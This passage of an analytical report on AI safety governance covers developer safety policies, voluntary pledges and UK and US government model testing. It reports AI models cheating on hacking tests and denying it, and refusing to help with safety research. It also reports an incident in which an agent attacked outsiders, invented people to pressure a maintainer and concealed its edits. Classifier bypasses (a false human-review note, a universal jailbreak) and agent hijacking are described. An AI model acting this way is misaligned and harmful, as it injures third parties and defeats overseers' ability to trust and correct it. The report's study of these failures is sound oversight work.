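| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, public safety goals, compulsory external review in some cases | No promise to meet the strictest safeguards regardless of what rivals do |
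| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request reviews and must approve reviewers | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff |

Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes, some of them based on experience. When it published version 2.0, it admitted to several lapses in the first year. It had finished one round of testing three days late, and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy required. That margin was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which accounts for both more computation and better algorithms, before a model became dangerous.

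The new version allowed six months between rounds of testing and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. These reasons are believable, and the company deserves credit for publishing its failures. Still, in both cases it missed a requirement and then relaxed it. An outside reviewer could have judged whether each requirement was faulty or the company had not tried hard enough to meet it.

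Anthropic made the security change in May 2025, the same month it first put the standard into force. The standard was meant to protect models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from many users getting around the safeguards, and that a widely shared trick would make this much easier than would theft of the model by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable for this threat, but it would have been more convincing some months earlier, before the company had to comply.

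### Whether the early promises were workable

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that general promise. In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why it no longer considered the old approach realistic.

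Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but often it could not. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

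The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but it thought they had moved slowly. It doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which said that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

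Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, which it had left largely undefined. It said this would have gone against the purpose of the policy. It also argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

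A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If competition justifies dropping the promise, outsiders should not have relied on it. Anthropic concedes that when it changed the rule, the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses and others race ahead, had "not yet arisen". Uncertainty about thresholds could also be a reason for more caution, and the company had applied its stricter biological safeguards before it was sure they were necessary.

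Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary, but only when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, or strong evidence that every rival at that level has good safeguards. Neither condition would hold in a close race with at least one careless rival. A binding promise would be hardest to keep in that situation, and the public would probably want one most then.

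The looser policy has not stopped Anthropic from slowing down. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks it should. In November 2026 it delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A strict rule might not have produced a better decision, but outsiders have no way to apply Amodei's test, which is whether the company is satisfied.

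Some critics think the whole approach has failed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that the Future of Life Institute and Max Tegmark attacked Anthropic that month for racing towards AI that can build itself. They object to the race itself, so rewording the policy would not satisfy them.

### A threshold that moved twice

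The definition of dangerously fast AI research has been especially hard to settle, and it helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed only when a single year brings that much.

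In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If human ideas and new chips contributed less each year and AI systems made up the difference, the models might be doing most of the work without crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that steady progress might well stay steady. METR's objection to the February report points to the opposite concern, that AI could change research dramatically well before it takes over completely.

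This dispute mattered less by November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because the rule on compulsory reviews could now apply. Even before then, METR had examined parts of the company's August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request a review, and thought that it should at least do so next time.

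Voluntary reviews can leave some risks unreviewed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity aspects, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. METR had reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its sections on those weapons. If reviewers choose their topics by expertise, as METR sensibly did, someone else has to review the rest.

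The July text was still the current version on December 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Amodei reported in November that the company had begun to let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. The policy does not mention such evaluators, so Anthropic could end the arrangement without revising the policy or explaining the change.

### OpenAI's unfinished standard

Like Anthropic, OpenAI wrote detailed rules for the dangers it expected soon and deferred the rules for later ones, so its *Preparedness Framework* still had no Critical standard when Astra approached that level in 2026.

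OpenAI had good reasons to postpone the details. In 2025 nobody had seen a model like Astra, and safeguards designed without one might have been useless. But the delay meant that OpenAI wrote its strictest requirements when they were hardest to meet and it had little time to consult anyone. It could have published a draft standard earlier and asked outsiders to criticise it, as it had done with the gpt-oss experiment.

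OpenAI had no duty to answer AI Lab Watch's uninvited criticism of the 2025 text. OpenAI had another chance to invite comments when it rewrote the text in 2026, before finalizing the new version. Some laws now require developers to justify changes to their frameworks, but developers can do so without first consulting anyone outside the company.

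## Voluntary pledges and the limits of self-regulation

Most of the outside review described so far took place because a company agreed to it. Since 2023, governments have tried to get more of it through voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. The White House secured such pledges in 2023 and 2026, and the British and South Korean governments did so in 2024.

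### The case for self-regulation

Companies know more about their models than any legislator, and much of what they know is unpublished. President Trump relied on this argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This knowledge is a good reason to involve companies in writing the rules, but a weaker reason to let them judge their own compliance, since METR found mistakes in Anthropic's reports that the company's staff had missed.

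Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can. House Speaker Mike Johnson said at the same event that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI.

An early law might also lock in a bad method. Anthropic's first safety policy required a safety margin, which the company dropped after about a year because it had concluded that nobody could calculate one with confidence. If Congress had copied the requirement in 2023, every developer might still be reporting a figure that meant little. But a law could require outside experts to check a company's tests without specifying which tests to use. The danger of acting early is mostly a reason to keep technical methods out of statutes. It isn't a reason to avoid penalties for skipping a review or lying to a reviewer.

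*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions further advantages of voluntary commitments. Companies can try different ways of meeting them and aim at something other than avoiding lawsuits, and the same pledge can work in countries with very different legal systems.

Governments can also get pledges when they can't get laws. Congress was deadlocked over AI in September 2026, and a bill failed to pass the Senate on the day Trump announced his accord with the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

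Finally, companies have commercial reasons to be careful. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump as saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Whether these reasons are enough depends on what a company stands to gain by being careless.

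### How competition can weaken review

Suppose that two companies, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can review its model fully, with outsiders who may delay the release, or lightly. The following figures are invented, and can be read as billions of dollars:

- The market is worth 10. The companies split it equally if they release at the same time, but a company that reviews lightly while its rival reviews fully gets there first and takes 8.
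- A full review costs the company 1.
- Each light review costs both companies 2 on average, because it makes an accident more likely and an accident would hurt the whole industry.

The table shows what each company earns.

| | B reviews fully | B reviews lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews fully** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A loses 1, B earns 6 |
| **A reviews lightly** | A earns 6, B loses 1 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

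If B reviews fully, A earns 6 instead of 4 by reviewing lightly. If B reviews lightly, A earns 1 instead of losing 1 by doing the same. A therefore gains 2 by cutting its review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both cut their reviews, they earn 1 each, although they could have earned 4 each by reviewing fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm that an accident would do to everyone else.

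The result depends on how much of the cost of an accident falls on the careless company. A gains 3 in sales and saves 1 in review costs by reviewing lightly, so it comes out ahead only if the extra risk costs it less than 4. Trump and Huang in effect argue that the cost to the company is high enough to keep it careful. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagrees. Duball quotes him as saying that race dynamics drive unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people", and that the remedy must include legal liability and regulation. Lawsuits could move some of the cost back to the companies. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face.

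Outside verification could change the companies' choices by exposing light reviews to a penalty. Suppose an auditor detects a light review with probability q, and the company then loses an amount F in fines or cancelled contracts. A light review is no longer profitable once q × F exceeds 2. The penalty would have to be above 4 if the auditor caught half of all light reviews, but only above about 2.2 if it caught nine in ten. If there is no penalty, q × F is zero however good the auditor is.

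Verification can help even without a penalty if the companies expect to compete again. Each could promise to review fully for as long as the other does, but such a promise is useful only if each can find out what the other did. A company that breaks the promise earns 6 once and then 1 in every later round, because its rival stops reviewing fully too. A company that keeps it earns 4 every time. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, keeping the promise pays when

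4/(1 − d) ≥ 6 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.4. In other words, the next round has to be worth at least 40% as much as this one. A company that expects its next model to decide the race will care much less about later rounds than that, so the arrangement is most likely to fail when the stakes are highest.

Companies' statements about slowing down fit this picture quite well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one too. But none offered to stop first, and they would stop only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

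Real companies don't always behave like A and B. Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Its leaders may care about safety for its own sake, or they may have thought an accident would cost the company more than the delay. The table shows only that being careful alone is expensive for companies under this kind of pressure.

Pledges would hold up better under the pressure if they came with a demanding standard and penalties for companies that fell short. But companies usually choose their own standard and face no penalty. According to Wang and colleagues, a company may refuse to take part, take part in name only, do some of what it promised, or do it in a way that nobody can verify. A public pledge can also make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

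### What the pledges said about outside experts

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The first was to have insiders and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The companies would draw on "independent domain experts" for every major public release covered by the pledge. They also promised to offer prizes to outsiders who reported flaws and to publish reports with the results of adversarial testing.

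These experts would test models but not review safety protocols. The companies would choose them, and the commitments guaranteed them no minimum time or access and no right to publish.

The promises about particular models were also narrow, applying only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4. A company could release a model slightly weaker than the market leader's without any outside testing and still keep its word.

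Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September 2023 under a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The revision compared a new model with the same company's best one, so a developer that trailed the leaders now had to have its strongest models tested. But testers now had to consider dangers such as weapons and hacking only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and companies could limit the information they shared to what their contracts allowed. Apple signed in July 2024.

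The companies intended both sets of commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The White House described the July commitments as "only a first step" towards binding rules.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 dealt with protocols directly. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more signed later. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable. In extreme cases, the companies would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

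The companies again promised external red-teaming. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by reporting that none had. They could change their approach as the science developed if they published their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Pause letter a year earlier, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

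### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

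- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

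This goes beyond the 2023 commitments because outsiders would examine how a company controls its models as well as test the models themselves. But the company still sets the standard, so a company with weak controls could pass. The four layers also don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings, and the company chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

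Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues report that it has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

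One of the signatories largely wrote the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg had sat next to Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the leaders agreed to it. Huang helped gather support. This probably made it easier to get six rivals to sign, but a text that has to suit them all is unlikely to demand much that any of them wasn't already willing to do.

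Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign, even though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. No European or Chinese developer signed.

The September text contained no deadlines. Stan reports that the White House published some in early December, after its AI task force met the six companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. No deadline covers completion of the audits, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had found anything.

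The table compares the four pledges.

| Pledge | Companies | What outsiders would do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 | Test models more powerful than the industry's best | With each major release |
| White House, September 2023 | 8, then Apple | Test models more powerful than the company's own best | With each major release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Test models for severe risks; any other role is up to the company | No date for outside work |
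| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Assess whether the company's controls work as it intends | Auditor hired by December 31; no date for finishing |

### Grading the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues checked how well the 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House by the end of 2024. The commitments were too vague to grade as written, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teaming. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count.

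The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, the equivalent of 25 indicators out of 30, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies had promised to publish reports about their models, but they had not agreed to publish evidence for most of the other commitments. They also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights do little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

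The scores could also be too generous. The researchers took companies' documents at face value, and a token outside test could earn the same yes-or-no point as a thorough one. The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything, because a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues count it as a finding that, more than two years after the pledge, the public could not tell what many of the companies had done about it.

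### Tracking the Seoul pledges

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 that had, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported in November 2025 that eight of the 20 signatories had not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

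The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter standard to the original 16 signatories just after the February deadline and found that most had not fully met the pledge. Meta was among those that fell short, although METR counts it among the companies with a published framework. A company can publish a document on severe risks without including everything it promised, so "12 out of 20" is best read as an upper limit on how many kept the pledge in full.

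Frameworks also vary in quality, and graders disagree about them. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The two projects used different criteria, so readers should be careful about small differences between companies in a single ranking.

### The AI Safety Index

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index covers far more than promises. It uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Institute staff collected evidence until June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent a survey to all nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The Institute averaged the reviewers'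 grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades exaggerate some gaps. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B-, and xAI was 0.05 points short of a pass. No company scored above a D+ in the weakest area, existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

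The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors did. They called this a "moving goalpost".

The Institute grades companies but also campaigns. It organised the Pause letter and launched the 2025 statement against superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed the 2025 statement. Both belong to an area with ten indicators. If the reviewers weighed those ten equally, these two would make up only about a thirtieth of the overall grade, too little to explain the low marks.

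The choice of reviewers probably matters more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of them, including Stuart Russell, share the Institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given higher grades for existential safety, or paid less attention to the subject. But the Institute published the evidence it gave the reviewers, so critics can check it and judge for themselves.

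Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies with open-weight models, since the businesses that use those models can add their own safeguards. It told Axios that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone would also be a risk. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacked the full safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume official statements are true. Like Wang and colleagues, it often can't tell a careless company from a secretive one. Both sets of grades are therefore weaker evidence than an audit with access to a company's records would be.

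### When pledges have held

Pledges have worked best when outsiders could easily see whether a company had kept them. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a particular kind of document by a set date, and anyone could name the companies that didn't. They also promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite them later, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had broken this promise.

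The 2023 commitments also mix specific promises with vague ones. People can check a membership list to see whether a company kept its promise to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards, but a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams could mean almost anything. The promise to protect model weights was fairly specific, but much of the evidence was secret, so the low scores could mean either that companies had poor security or that they merely said little about it.

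A deadline is not much use if the parties disagree about when it applies, as Google and its critics did over whether the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as deployed.

A company may face no consequences even when it clearly and publicly fails to keep a pledge. In July 2026, 17 months after the Seoul deadline, the Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish full frameworks. Public criticism was the main sanction available, and it had not been enough to make them do so.

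Wang and colleagues suggest that future pledges state both a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also suggest different commitments for companies in different parts of the industry, and a public report from each signatory after six months that includes what it changed because of the pledge. They note that a 2024 White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse already follows some of this advice.

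By this measure, the December deadlines improve on the September accord. On January 1, 2027, journalists can ask all six companies whether they have hired an auditor and who it is. The internal standards due a month later will be harder to check unless the companies publish them. The audits themselves have no deadline.

Companies also seem to do more when a pledge is about to become law. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The timing doesn't prove that the laws were the cause, but xAI probably didn't publish its new framework to please its critics, since it ignored the Institute's survey and got a failing grade. A law can also cover companies that never signed a pledge and allow fines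 for those that break one.

Some companies want such laws. In December 2026 Microsoft, which had stayed out of the accord, called for safety regulation in *AI Safety Can't Wait*. It proposed independent assessment by qualified third parties and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and described the current race as one "run without rules". Microsoft might benefit if such rules slowed its competitors, but the example of A and B suggests another reason for a company to ask for regulation. Each would rather earn 4 with both reviewing fully than 1 with both reviewing lightly, but neither can make the other review fully.

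## Testing by government institutes

The best-known government institutes that test AI models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both, so a developer cannot punish them by withholding a fee, but it can refuse to give them access to an unreleased model.

### Two institutes and their changes of name

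The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. The US government announced an institute with the same name that week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. By February 2024 the British institute had, by its own account, begun testing models before release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together and to share research, access and staff.

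Both governments shifted their emphasis from safety to security in 2025. The British institute took its present name in February, and ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not bias or free speech. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI and asked it to look for national security risks in American and foreign models. CAISI was also supposed to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which could conflict with its job of testing those companies' products. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

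ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American body's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain then promised its institute another £120 million.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Present name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
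| Parent body | The government's science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About eight times the American one | $10 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

### How a state test works

Institutes need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement. In 2026 AISI tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

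The developer then provides the model, often for only a few days, and AISI can have the filters against hacking switched off.

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. An AI agent has to complete many steps by itself to find a protected piece of data in the network. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

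AISI also tests whether models misbehave when they have the chance. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as a much harder scientific problem than measuring what models can do. AISI has tested models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research.

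Government institutes face the same measurement problems as other testers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI looked for cheating on its hacking tasks in July 2026, all five models it tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

After testing, the institute reports privately to the developer and may publish a summary. The private report can include working attacks that would be dangerous to publish. The summary often comes out after the model has been released. For instance, AISI announced on September 28, 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra had been on general release since early September.

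### What the joint tests changed

The two institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks.

A month later the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, again after the release. o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of the other models tested solved 35%. On the British institute's own set of challenges, o1 did worse than the best comparison model. Either institute's results alone would have been misleading about how o1 ranked, which is a good argument for having two institutes.

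The clearest effects on developers came from work in 2025 to find flaws in particular products. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. Other protections made each flaw look harmless by itself. CAISI's engineers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent through text it read. This let them take over the session about half the time and then impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

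AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by attacking them. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models that would not refuse requests, and the private reasoning of the program that monitored conversations. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of them.

Both institutes also attacked Anthropic's classifiers. They could fool early versions with a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works for many requests. It hid harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers did not recognise. Anthropic reported that it restructured its safeguards rather than just blocking that method.

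These results are better than those of most outside reviews, though the evidence comes largely from the companies' own accounts. As in METR's earlier work with Anthropic, successful attacks led to repairs. No institute in these cases got a company to change a danger threshold or delay a release, as far as the public record shows.

### What the institutes cannot do

Neither institute can block a model's release or compel a developer to hand over a model, but the EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors of AISI, which its website calls a research organisation. It therefore has no more right to an unreleased model than METR does.

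The institutes also rarely review a whole protocol. They test a model's abilities or safeguards, but don't usually check whether the company followed its own safety framework or whether that framework is good. AISI has come closer to reviewing whole protocols than CAISSI. It organised a conference on safety frameworks in 2024 and has published templates for safety cases. In July 2026 it described its attacks on the internal monitors that frontier companies use, and in October it set out the technical practices it considers most urgent, though companies are free to ignore this advice.

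The US government has kept part of its approach to testing secret. On August 3, 2026, the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as voluntary and concerned with hacking. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. CAISI has a role in these tests. NIST also has a separate platform that will grade models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

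Federal testing before release formally depends on the companies' consent, but they may not feel free to refuse after the administration's restrictions on new models that summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require a licence for each advanced model as, in effect, formalising the administration's current approach. If that is right, the government can hold up a model, but the White House has that power rather than the testers. A company would also struggle to challenge a decision based on unpublished measures.

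The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the House in early December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### The test that reached real people

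In July 2026 AISI compared two of its cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. As was normal for its hacking tests, it gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because that had never seemed necessary.

In 10 of the runs, agents acted against people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that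 in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But in some runs the agent had correct instructions and still attacked outsiders.

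AISI's security team discovered the problem on July 28, when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the activity had started on July 25, and AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

### Two accounts of the same test

AISI and Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour separately and published their findings on the same day in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined whether the model had failed to respect its limits, as well as the weaknesses in AISI's own security. AISI's researchers recreated the scenario, this time in a real simulation, to test the obvious defence that the model had thought everything was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5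 often did reason that its targets were part of the test, but that its justifications were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behaviour.

If a model can reason its way into treating a victim as imaginary, a reviewer who reads that reasoning to judge the model's intentions and accepts it as an excuse will miss real failures. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

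Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. It notes that AISI deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models were off, but it does not use this to excuse the model. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty.

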